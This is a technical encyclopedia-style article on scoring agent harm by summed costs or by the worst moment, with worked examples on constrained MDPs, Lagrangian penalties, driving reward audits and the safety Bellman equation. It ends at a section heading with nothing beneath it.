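# Worst-moment and cumulative measures of harm in agent objectives

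## Background: turning a sequence of harms into one number

Worst-moment and cumulative measures of harm are two ways of scoring an agent's behaviour over time. An agent is any system that repeatedly acts on its surroundings, such as a delivery drone, a controller in a chemical plant, or a language model working through a long job on someone's computer. Such a system can do harm at any step. To train or check it, its designers have to compare whole courses of action, so they need a single number for each one. A cumulative measure adds up the harm over time, while a worst-moment measure counts only the harm at the single worst point. The choice between them makes no difference on many problems, but on others they favour opposite behaviour.

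### The agent and its record of harm

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some *state*, a description of everything in the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an *action*, and the situation changes to a new state, partly by chance. The agent's *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action or a set of probabilities over actions. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of alternating states and actions, which Feinberg and Shwartz write as $x_0a_0x_1a_1\ldots$ in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their handbook on these processes. An *episode* is one bounded run, and nothing after it ends counts in training or evaluation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) fix its length in advance in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

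The *harm signal* $h$ assigns a number to each state. For example, US rules require five miles of horizontal separation between two aircraft en route, a case that Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) use to introduce their subject in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. If $h$ is five minus the distance in miles, then it is −3 when the aircraft are eight miles apart, a margin of three miles, and +1 when they are four miles apart, a breach. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, also count a state as a failure exactly when $h$ is above zero, but their $h$ is zero in all other states. Allowing negative values shows how close a near miss came to a breach. Many authors flip the sign and track the smallest safety margin instead of the largest harm, which is equivalent.

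A *cost* is a non-negative number assigned to a step, and it is a cruder measure than the harm signal. Designers can derive it from the harm signal in several ways, such as using the size of the breach, $\max(0, h)$, which gives a cost of 1 for aircraft four miles apart and 0 for aircraft eight miles apart. They can also assign a cost of 1 to any breach, whatever its size. Both methods discard the margin of safety, so aircraft 5.1 miles apart and aircraft 50 miles apart both have a cost of zero.

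### The two criteria in symbols

Write $c_t$ for the cost at step $t$, $h_t$ for the harm signal at step $t$, and $T$ for the last step of the episode. The *summed criterion* judges a trajectory by

$$J_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t c_t$$

and the *worst-moment criterion* judges it by

$$J_{\text{max}} = \max_{0 \le t \le T} h_t .$$

Lower is better in both. The symbol $\gamma$ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later harms. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a harm one step ahead counts at 99 percent of its full weight, and a harm 100 steps ahead at about 37 percent. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives the plain sum. One reason to discount is to keep the total finite. As Feinberg and Shwartz point out, an agent that runs forever can accumulate an infinite total, which can't be usefully compared with another infinite total. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the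 total can never exceed 100 times the largest possible cost. *$\lambda$-Reachability* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ more literally as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Under that interpretation, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ has roughly a 2 percent chance of still running at step 400.

Because of chance, one policy can lead to many trajectories, so designers usually take the expected value of either formula, which is the average over trajectories weighted by their probability. The order of the operations doesn't matter for a sum, but it does for a maximum. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a harm of 10 falls at step 1 or at step 2. The average harm at each step is 5, so the maximum of the averages is 5. But every possible trajectory has a maximum harm of 10, so the average of the maximums is 10. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report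 in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that an early method for learning to maximise a peak reward swapped the average and the maximum, and so optimised the wrong quantity.

One more term. The *value* of a state is the number that a criterion assigns to the future from that state onward, under a given policy. Agents learn values because a value breaks a long future into one step plus the rest. For the sum, the value now is the present cost plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. For the maximum, it is the larger of the present harm and the value of the next state. Tang and colleagues build their method on this shared shape, and it is why an algorithm designed for sums can often be adapted to a maximum. (The worst-moment value of a state under the best available policy has its own name, the safety value.)

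### Three plans

Suppose an agent can follow one of three plans in a 500-step episode. Plan A does harm 1 at each of steps 1 to 30. Plan B does harm 10 once, at step 5. Plan C does harm 12 once, at step 400. At all other steps the harm signal is at or below zero, and each breach counts at its full size.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 30 | 10 | 12 | B |
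| Worst moment | 1 | 10 | 12 | A |
| Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.99$ | about 25.8 | about 9.5 | about 0.2 | C |

Each plan ranks best under one measure. Plan C does the largest single harm of the three but still comes out far ahead under discounting, because $0.99^{400}$ is about 0.018, which shrinks a harm of 12 to about 0.2. C's total stays below B's until $\gamma$ reaches about 0.9995. Plan A never has the lowest sum, because B's total is lower than A's for every $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Designers who think that thirty small harms are better than one large one therefore cannot get that ranking by adjusting the discount. They have to change how they penalize harm at each step or stop adding up the penalties across steps.

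Changing the charge is a separate decision that also affects the results. If the designers charge a flat 1 for every breach, the plain sums become 30, 1 and 1, so B and C tie. If they also use the worst moment instead of the sum, all three plans tie at 1, and the measure no longer distinguishes a scrape from a crash.

So a designer makes at least two choices before training starts: how to measure harm at a step, and how to total the measurements. Better training does not remove either choice. Given the same plans and harm readings, three perfect optimisers would pick three different plans if their designers had totalled harm in the three ways above. Tang and colleagues illustrate the same point about rewards with a small diagram of three policies, where the sum, mean and maximum of the same rewards favour different policies. They recommend changing the totalling rule rather than the rewards,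 because rewards often have a meaning in the task, such as money or distance, and people who redesign them by hand tend to introduce errors that an agent can exploit.

### Why the totalling rule is a choice about values

Workplace law uses both criteria, and which one applies depends on the substance. eCFR's *Gases, vapors, fumes, dusts, and mists*, a US federal rule on the air that workers breathe, gives some substances a ceiling that exposure "must at no time exceed" and limits others by their average over eight hours. Because the shift length is fixed, the average ranks shifts in the same order as the sum. Manganese has both limits. In Oregon OSHA's *Adoption of Rules to Reduce Manganese Permissible Exposure Limit* (2021), the state's workplace safety agency set the eight-hour average at 0.1 milligrams per cubic metre and kept a ceiling of 5. Each limit rules out some exposures that the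 other allows. A welder who breathes a steady 0.2 all day is at twice the permitted average but well below the ceiling. Another who breathes 6 for five minutes and clean air for the rest of the shift exceeds the ceiling, with an average of only about 0.06.

Under the federal rule, the employer assesses the ceiling as a 15-minute average where instantaneous monitoring is not feasible, so even a worst-moment rule requires a choice about how long a moment lasts.

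People's own judgements of bad experiences don't point to one rule. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. On another occasion they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most still found painful. The longer trial is worse by the sum, but the two are equal by the worst moment. When asked later which trial they would rather repeat, most people chose the longer one, which matches neither rule. Psychologists explain this by the peak-end rule: people remember an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending. But the rule seems to weaken for milder experiences. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a study of ordinary days in three national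 samples found that the average feeling, weighted by duration, best predicted how people rated the day afterwards, which is much closer to a sum. In any case, how people remember harm is weak evidence about how much of it an agent should be allowed to do.

There is a more exact way to see what a sum takes for granted. Much of reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial and error against a numerical reward, rests on the "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture any goal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of someone's preferences for this to hold when the reward depends only on the latest step. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth is new, and it concerns time. Take two possible histories, $A$ and $B$, and put the same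 step $t$ in front of each. The difference in their utility $u$ must then change by a fixed factor:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)] .$$

The factor may depend on the step, but it may not depend on the histories that follow.

An agent that minimises its expected worst moment breaks this condition. Plans A and B from the table have worst moments of 1 and 10. If a step of harm 12 is added before each plan, both worst moments become 12, so the gap shrinks from 9 to 0 and the factor would have to be 0. If the same step is added before two histories whose worst moments are 20 and 30, the gap stays at 10 and the factor would have to be 1, so no single factor fits both cases. Under a worst-moment criterion, a bad enough past makes later, smaller harms irrelevant, whereas under a sum they count exactly as they would have anyway. Which of these is right for a given kind of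 harm is an ethical or practical question that algebra can't settle. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the reward hypothesis among its dogmas for much the same reason, and asks researchers to notice which goals they rule out when they write a goal down as a reward.

### Where the two criteria come from

The summed criterion developed in operations research, the mathematics of running stockrooms, factories and networks. Feinberg and Shwartz trace Markov decision processes to work of the 1940s and 1950s on inventory control, statistical sampling and games. Most researchers optimised a single objective until about the early 1980s, when attention moved to problems with several objectives, many of them from communication networks. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where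 each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay and lost data. According to its publisher, Routledge, Altman's book on constrained Markov decision processes treats a controller that minimises one cost while keeping others within limits. A limit on the total suits lost data well enough, since one lost packet is much like the next.

Budgets of this kind later became one of the most popular ways to build safety into reinforcement learning. Wachi and colleagues attribute this partly to convenience, because a sum of costs has the same mathematical structure as a sum of rewards, so methods for one carry over to the other. That is a good reason for an engineer to start with a budget, but it doesn't show whether the harm in question adds up.

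The worst-moment criterion comes from reachability analysis, a branch of control engineering used to determine whether a system can ever enter a forbidden region. Bansal and colleagues set up the aircraft example as a game in which one aircraft tries to keep its distance and the other is treated as an adversary steering toward it. The analyst works out the states from which the adversary can force a loss of separation. To compute the answer to this yes-or-no question, engineers measure how close the system gets to the forbidden region. They use the worst value over the whole flight because a breach at any instant is a breach. In 1989, E. N. Barron and H. Ishii published a Bellman equation (a formula linking the value of a state to the value of the next) for minimising the maximum cost, which *Optimal synthesis for a class of L∞ optimal control problems* (2023) still cites. The method is also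 still used to avoid collisions. *Hamilton--Jacobi Reachability for Spacecraft Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies the same kind of game to two satellites in one orbit.

The traditions stayed apart for so long mostly because of limited computing power. Classical reachability solvers lay a grid over the possible states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about six variables. Reinforcement learning can handle far more, but its standard methods add up payoffs over time. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, adapted those methods to the worst moment and learned safe policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. They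 call a payoff that adds up over time "unsuitable for reasoning about safety". That seems right for a mid-air collision, and for a robot described by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which must not let go of a glass until the glass is on a stable surface, because one early release makes the task fail for good. As a general statement it goes too far, because the welder breathing 0.2 milligrams of manganese all day is being harmed even though no moment of that day is worse than the others.

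## Adding harm up: costs, budgets and exchange rates

The welder's eight-hour average works like a budget, because cleaner hours can offset a bad one. Designers of learning agents set similar budgets with a *constrained Markov decision process*, the subject of Altman's 1999 book. The agent earns reward for doing its task and incurs costs, counted separately, for doing harm. The designers want the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a fixed *cost budget*.

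### The constrained problem

As Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) set it out in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le b,$$

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $b$ is the budget. One problem can have several costs with a budget for each. A hospital delivery robot might have one budget for bumping into furniture and another for blocking corridors.

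The budget applies to the average over episodes. With a budget of 25, a policy may run up a cost of 60 in some episodes as long as its average cost is no more than 25. Gu and colleagues also list a stricter version, which requires an episode's total cost to stay within the budget with at least a chosen probability. This limits how often a very bad episode can happen, which a budget on the average does not.

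### Why sums are convenient

Under a sum, the value of a state is the present cost plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state. To see why, write out the value $V(s)$ of state $s$ in full:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \ldots \mid s_0 = s\big].$$

Every term after the first contains a factor $\gamma$. Taking that factor out leaves $c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \ldots$, which is just the discounted cost from the next state onward. So

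$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big],$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. This is the *Bellman equation* for discounted cost.

To solve the equation, an algorithm can start from any guess for $V$, put it into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. This works because the update is a *contraction*. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 100 in any state. After one update the costs $c(s,a)$ cancel, and the remaining difference in each state is $\gamma$ times an average of the old differences. That average is at most 100, so the guesses now differ by at most $100\gamma$. The gap falls below 1 after 44 updates with $\gamma = 0.9$, and after 459 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The true cost satisfies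 the equation, so the update doesn't change it, and every other guess converges to it. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) use the same property without a discount by assuming that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

Sums have another convenient property, which is that the total depends only on how often the agent does each thing in each state. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Researchers call $d$ the *occupation measure*. The two totals are then

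$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad C(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, c(s,a).$$

Both are linear in $d$, so if the agent visits a harmful state twice as often, that state contributes twice as much to the total, whatever else happens in the episode.

The frequency of harm at each step isn't enough to determine the expected worst moment. In the earlier coin-toss example, where a harm of 10 falls at either step 1 or step 2, the expected worst moment is 10. If the coin instead decided between harm at both steps and harm at neither, it would be 5, even though each step would be just as likely to bring harm as before.

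Linearity turns the constrained problem into a *linear program*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably. The unknowns are the numbers $d(s,a)$, none of them negative. The software maximises total reward subject to the budget and to a bookkeeping rule for each state: the number of visits to a state has to match the number of arrivals there. In symbols,

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = \rho_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, d(s,a),$$

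where $\rho_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The policy then follows from the solution. If the agent should visit a state ten times and take one action in seven of those visits, it takes that action there with probability 0.7. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends this approach to problems with infinitely many states, as long as someone could in principle list them.

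A linear program works only if the transition probabilities are known, though, and the state space is small enough to write down. A robot with a camera meets neither condition. Chow and colleagues give these requirements as one main reason constrained problems had not caught on in reinforcement learning by 2018.

### A price on harm

When the linear program is out of reach, a well-known alternative is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the budget with a price. The price is a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the agent maximises

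$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - b\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ the budget $b$ only adds a constant, so this is an ordinary problem with reward $r - \lambda c$ at each step. Any standard algorithm can train on it. What remains is to find the right price, which the method does by trial and error. After each round of training it measures the cost and updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C(\pi) - b)\big),$$

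where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The price goes up while the agent is over budget and comes down while it is under.

Suppose the budget is 25 and $\alpha$ is 0.01. The price starts at 0, so the agent ignores harm and incurs a cost of 60. That is 35 over budget, so the price rises to 0.35. The agent now loses 0.35 of reward for each unit of cost, and more training brings its cost down to 40. That is still 15 over budget, so the price rises to 0.50. The cost then drops to 20, which is 5 under budget, and the price falls to 0.45. If all goes well, the process settles where the cost equals the budget, or at a price of zero if the most rewarding policy is already within budget.

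The final penalty per unit of harm is an exchange rate between harm and reward. If it is 0.45, increasing the harm budget from 25 to 26 would raise the agent's expected reward by about 0.45.

A budget appeals to designers because it saves them from guessing this rate. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, which introduced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers set the fine before training and then find out how the car drives. If trips pay well enough, a car that crashes often can still make a profit. With a budget, the designers choose an acceptable number of collisions, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car stays within that limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed making constrained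 problems the standard way to study agents that have to stay safe while they are still learning.

The Lagrangian method is a poor fit for that last purpose. In the example above, the agent was over budget in two rounds out of three, which on a real robot would have meant real collisions. Chow and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian policy is safe only in the limit, with little guarantee about the policies produced during training, and that adjusting the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together tends to be numerically unstable.

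Chow and colleagues' own method gives each state an allowance $L(s)$, and the starting state's allowance is no more than the budget $b$. In every state, the agent may choose only actions for which the immediate harm plus the expected allowance of the next state is no more than the current allowance. An agent that always follows this rule can't exceed the budget on average, because each step's harm is subtracted from the remaining allowance. The main advantage is that the rule also holds during training. However, the method must start from a policy already known to meet the budget, and Chow and colleagues can guarantee that it finds the best policy only if the starting policy is close enough to the best one.

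### What a positive budget permits

Whichever method the designers use, a positive budget permits some harm. If more harm brings more reward, the best policy uses the whole budget.

To see why, suppose the budget is 25. A cautious policy has an expected reward of 100 and an expected cost of 20, and a reckless one has an expected reward of 140 and an expected cost of 60. If the agent chooses between them at random before each episode, with a one in eight chance of the reckless policy, the expected cost is $20 + 40/8 = 25$, exactly on budget, and the expected reward rises to $100 + 40/8 = 105$. Mixing improves any policy that is under budget in this way, as long as some policy that exceeds the budget has a higher reward. So designers who set 25 as an upper bound, hoping for a lower cost, should expect an average cost of 25. The one episode in eight that uses the reckless policy has an expected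 cost of 60, more than twice the budget.

The mixture also shows why the best policy under a budget may have to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a problem with $M$ budgets has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than one that never randomises. With a single budget, the agent therefore randomises between two actions in at most one state and takes a fixed action in every other. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar bound for long-run averages, showing that with $K$ limits the agent never needs to randomise in more than $K$ states.

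*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which an agent has two actions. The safe one earns nothing and changes nothing. The harmful one earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure one step later, at a cost of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, an extreme value that keeps the arithmetic simple, and the budget is 0.01.

Let $\theta$ be the probability that the agent takes the harmful action, and suppose it makes this choice only once. The failure comes one step later, so its discounted cost is 0.1 and the expected cost is $0.1\,\theta$. The budget requires $0.1\,\theta \le 0.01$, so $\theta$ can be at most 0.1. Expected reward rises with $\theta$, so the best policy takes the harmful action with probability exactly 0.1. (If the agent faces the choice again at every step until it fails, the same budget allows a probability of 1/11 each time.) With this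 discount, a budget of 0.01 therefore allows a ten percent chance of failure rather than one percent.

Now replace the budget with a fixed penalty $p$ for failing. Up to a constant factor, the agent maximises

$$\theta\,(1 - 0.1\,p).$$

If $p$ is below 10, the bracket is positive and the best choice is $\theta = 1$, which means failing every time. If $p$ is above 10, the bracket is negative and the best choice is $\theta = 0$. At exactly 10, the bracket is zero and every $\theta$ scores the same, so the policy the designers want, $\theta = 0.1$, ties with the policy that always fails. No fixed penalty makes $\theta = 0.1$ the only best choice. This doesn't contradict the theory of Lagrange multipliers, which guarantees that the right policy is optimal at some penalty, but not that it is the only optimal policy. Massiani and colleagues conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks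 with a positive budget, though they prove that a large enough penalty does work when the budget is zero and the agent's actions have predictable results.

An adjustable price behaves oddly here too. Suppose the agent responds perfectly to each new price. When the price is just under 10, the agent always takes the harmful action and goes over budget by 0.09. When it is just over 10, the agent never takes that action and stays under budget by 0.01. The price therefore rises nine times as fast as it falls, and is below 10 in about one round in ten. Averaged over all the rounds, the agent takes the harmful action a tenth of the time, as the budget requires. But if the engineers stop training and deploy the current policy, it will either always take the harmful action or never take it. To meet the budget as the average does, they would have to keep policies from many rounds and pick among them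 at random.

This kind of coin toss may also be hard to defend in public. A hospital could accept a robot that occasionally bumps into a trolley because the corridors are crowded. It might be less willing to accept a robot with the same expected cost that could avoid every bump but has a policy of causing one on a tenth of its rounds because the budget allows it.

### The case for adding up

The best reason to add harms up is that many harms accumulate. A sum distinguishes an agent that blocks a fire exit for an hour from one that blocks it for a minute, and an agent that leaks a thousand customers' addresses, one at a time, from one that leaks a single address. Chow and colleagues argue that in applications from robot motion planning to finance, it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over single states and actions. One of their examples is a limit on an agent's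 visits to undesirable states, which makes sense only if a small number of visits is tolerable.

Summing harm also lets designers weigh safety against usefulness, which they can't avoid doing when outcomes involve chance. Any car that is driven has some chance of hitting something. If crashes must never happen, the only acceptable policy is to stay parked, and if parked cars can be hit too, no policy is acceptable. Massiani and colleagues concede this about their own approach, which relies on avoiding failure with certainty, and they recommend bounding the risk instead where no policy can do that.

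A budget can express such a bound in terms that people outside the project can check. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting, the expected total cost of an episode is the probability that it ends in a crash. A regulator can compare that probability with accident statistics. A penalty for a crash in units of reward is much harder to judge, because the designers made up the units.

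None of this shows that the harms in a given sum are interchangeable. A budget cannot correct for giving every collision the same penalty, but designers can change the penalties and still add them up. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) describe driving rewards that penalize hitting people more than hitting objects, and one whose penalty grows with the square of the car's speed at impact.

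### The exchange rates in published driving rewards

Most of the driving rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed have no budget for harm. The designers add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, sometimes with weights, and train the agent on the total. The collision penalty therefore sets the exchange rate between harm and the other terms. Designers usually choose this penalty by hand and may never work out how much harm it leads the agent to accept.

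Adding penalties together can go wrong when a road is blocked. Suppose, for illustration, that a car loses 0.1 points for every second without progress and 10 points for a collision. If a stationary obstacle blocks the lane, waiting 100 seconds loses as many points as driving into the obstacle, so a car that expects a longer wait scores higher by crashing at once. Abouelazm and colleagues take this scenario from Knox and colleagues, who published the most thorough audit of such rewards in 2021.

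Knox and colleagues compared a car that reaches its destination, one that crashes on the way, and one that stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the crash last, but it earned a higher total reward than staying parked under seven of the nine published reward functions the researchers tested.

They then asked how much risk each reward tolerates. Let $G$ be the total reward for a trip. The *indifference point* is the probability $p$ of arriving safely at which a risky drive scores the same as staying parked:

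$$p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{park}}.$$

Suppose a made-up reward gives 10 points per kilometre, subtracts 100 for a crash and gives nothing for parking. A 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, while a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. If $p$ is the chance of finishing a trip without a crash, driving and parking score the same on average when $100p - 50(1 - p) = 0$, which gives $p = 1/3$. A car that crashes on two trips out of three therefore does as well as a parked one. Three such trips cover 20 kilometres and include two crashes, or one every 10 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than that scores better by driving.

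The designers can also work backwards from a crash rate to a penalty, and the result may be a number few people would reach by intuition. If they want driving to score higher than parking only for cars that crash less than once in a million kilometres, the penalty has to be 10 million points, or 100,000 times the reward for the whole trip.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 in the United States. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score higher by driving than by parking.

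The calculation assumes no discounting, although most agents train with a discount. The effect of discounting depends on when the reward arrives. If reward builds up evenly along the road and the risk of a crash is the same on every kilometre, discounting doesn't change the break-even point, because each stretch of road is worth driving or not on its own. If most of the reward comes on arrival, discounting shrinks it more than it shrinks a crash halfway, so the reward is stricter about crashes than the undiscounted figure suggests. For a single trip that ends in a crash, discounting makes the crash count for less. Racing games are an exception to the comparison itself. A crash in a game hurts nobody and a parked car can't win, so a reward written for one can reasonably rank a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked.

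Designers reply that, in practice, heavy penalties teach a car not to move. Early in training, a car steers more or less at random and crashes on almost every attempt. If each crash subtracts millions of points, the car learns that staying parked scores best long before it learns to steer, and it may never drive again. Massiani and colleagues warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration, even though in their theory a larger penalty does no harm.

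Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to a more recent driving agent in *CaRL*. They give the car up to 100 points for completing its route and deduct 1 point for a collision, which also ends the episode. They kept the penalty that small so that, early in training, the car would not score worse by driving than by staying parked. By the test of Knox and colleagues, a crash halfway along the route scores about 49 and staying parked scores 0, ignoring deductions for lesser offences such as speeding.

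A crash loses the car the rest of the route as well as the 1 point, so the highest possible score still goes to a car that finishes without an infraction. But that helps only when such a drive is possible. Suppose an obstacle blocks the road halfway along the route. The car can wait until the episode ends, with 50 points, or try to get past. If it gets past and finishes, it scores 100, and if it crashes, it scores 49. Without discounting, trying gives a higher expected score as long as the chance of a crash is below 50/51, or about 98 percent. The loss from a crash also shrinks as the car nears its destination, and with 1 percent of the route left it is only 2 points.

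The results in *CaRL* support the designers' worry about cars that learn not to move, though heavy penalties weren't the cause. Jaeger and colleagues also trained cars on an older reward that adds up separate terms for speed, position and orientation. In one training setup, the cars stood still on many routes because a stationary car in the right place still collected points for position and orientation. Some cars trained on that reward learned to sit through green lights, because standing still at a red light earned a steady reward for correct speed. Since the rewards were summed over time, the agent gained by making a rewarded situation last. With its simpler reward and far more training data, the *CaRL* agent reached 64 on a driving score that combines route completion with infractions. Two older learning agents scored 42 and 57 points lower.

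The practical reply explains why designers choose small penalties, but it doesn't justify the resulting exchange rate. A single fixed penalty has to be small enough for the car to start driving during training, but it also sets how many crashes a kilometre of progress is worth, which is a question of values. An adjustable penalty can partly separate these two roles, because it can start near zero while the car learns to steer and rise once the car can avoid crashes. The designers would still have to choose the budget, but they would be choosing a crash rate openly.

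Later work has mostly looked at how to check rewards in general. Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, and the only approach they found was Knox and colleagues' list of eight manual checks. They add that some of these checks are hard to carry out, since nobody can examine every road situation by hand to see whether a reward encourages bad behaviour. They don't repeat the crash-rate calculation for newer rewards.

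*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more general tool, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely the ranking produced by a reward and its discount factor matches a person's ranking of possible outcomes. Those outcomes can include gambles, such as a trip with a one in a thousand chance of a crash, so the tool could in principle detect the kind of exchange rate that Knox and colleagues found. It requires people's preferences but not a known correct reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested it with people designing rewards for a simulated spacecraft landing. The coefficient helped them design effective rewards, but they still went through 40 design iterations on a task far simpler than driving in traffic.

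## Taking the worst moment: the safety value and its Bellman equation

Budgets and penalties both require designers to decide how much harm to accept over a whole episode. Under the worst-moment criterion, designers instead set a limit that applies at every moment, by choosing where the harm signal $h$ crosses zero. What they then need to know is whether an agent in a given state can stay within the limit from now on. The *safety value* of a state $s$ is the lowest worst-moment harm that any policy can still achieve from there:

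$$V(s) = \min_\pi \; \max_{t \ge 0} \; h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

If $V(s)$ is at most zero, some policy keeps the agent within the limit forever. Otherwise, every policy eventually breaches the limit. The tutorial *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite sign, so its safe states have values at or above zero.

### Deriving the equation

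Suppose for now that each action has one predictable result. The maximum over the whole future then splits into the present and the rest:

$$\max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t) = \max\Big\{h(s_0),\; \max_{t \ge 1} h(s_t)\Big\}.$$

No policy can change $h(s_0)$, because the agent is already in that state. A policy makes a difference only through the second term, and the best it can do there is to pick the action whose next state $s'$ has the lowest safety value. So

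$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the *safety Bellman equation*. It has no discount factor, unlike the equation for discounted cost. *A Generalization of Bellman's Equation with Application to Path Planning, Obstacle Avoidance* (2020) extends the same step-by-step approach to a wider class of objectives that don't add up over time.

### A robot, a wet floor and a glass door

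A robot rolls toward a glass door at one metre per step. It must stay at least a metre away, so let $h$ be 1 minus its distance from the door in metres. At the 4-metre mark it can either brake, which brings it to rest at 3 metres, or keep rolling. The floor is wet from the 3-metre mark to the door and the brakes don't hold there, so a robot still rolling at 3 metres slides into the door and stays against it.

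| State | $h$ now | Next state | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the door | +1 | the same | +1 |
| Rolling, 1 m away | 0 | against the door | +1 |
| Rolling, 2 m away | −1 | rolling, 1 m | +1 |
| Rolling, 3 m away | −2 | rolling, 2 m | +1 |
| Parked, 3 m away | −2 | the same | −2 |
| Rolling, 4 m away | −3 | parked, 3 m, or rolling, 3 m | −2 |
| Rolling, 5 m away | −4 | rolling, 4 m | −2 |

We find the values by working backwards. A robot against the door stays there, so its value is +1, and a parked robot stays parked, so its value is −2. One metre from the door, the value is the larger of the current 0 and the +1 that follows, which is +1. The value is also +1 for the robot rolling at 3 metres, since it has no choice but to continue. The robot's only choice is at 4 metres, where braking leads to a value of −2 and rolling on leads to +1. Braking gives the lower value, so the value at 4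 metres is the larger of the current −3 and −2, which is −2.

At 3 metres, the parked robot and the rolling robot have the same harm signal, −2, but their safety values have opposite signs. The rolling robot won't breach anything for three more steps, but it cannot prevent the breach, so it is in an *irrecoverable state*. The states with values at or below zero make up the *safe set*, which mathematicians also call the viability kernel, and the zero level of $V$ marks its edge.

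In larger problems, the shape of the safe set can be hard to guess from the limit alone. In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) consider two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. They note that the dangerous region extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but not much behind it, because aircraft always move forward. Wang and colleagues compute the safe set of a small car on a race track, using its position, heading, speed and turning rate. At low speed the safe set fills most of the track, but its edge moves inward as speed rises because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

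Predictable results are a strong assumption. When the wind or another driver can interfere, the usual approach is to treat the disturbance as an adversary and take the worst case at each step:

$$V(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_a \max_d V(s')\Big\},$$

where $d$ is the disturbance. This can be very cautious. If the robot's brakes fail once in a thousand attempts and the designers count that failure as a possible disturbance, the value at 4 metres becomes +1, exactly as if the brakes never worked. Mitchell and colleagues point out a related problem with quantities that are uncertain but constant, such as a vehicle's weight. The equation allows the adversary to change them from moment to moment, which may be far too pessimistic.

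### What the sign and the size mean

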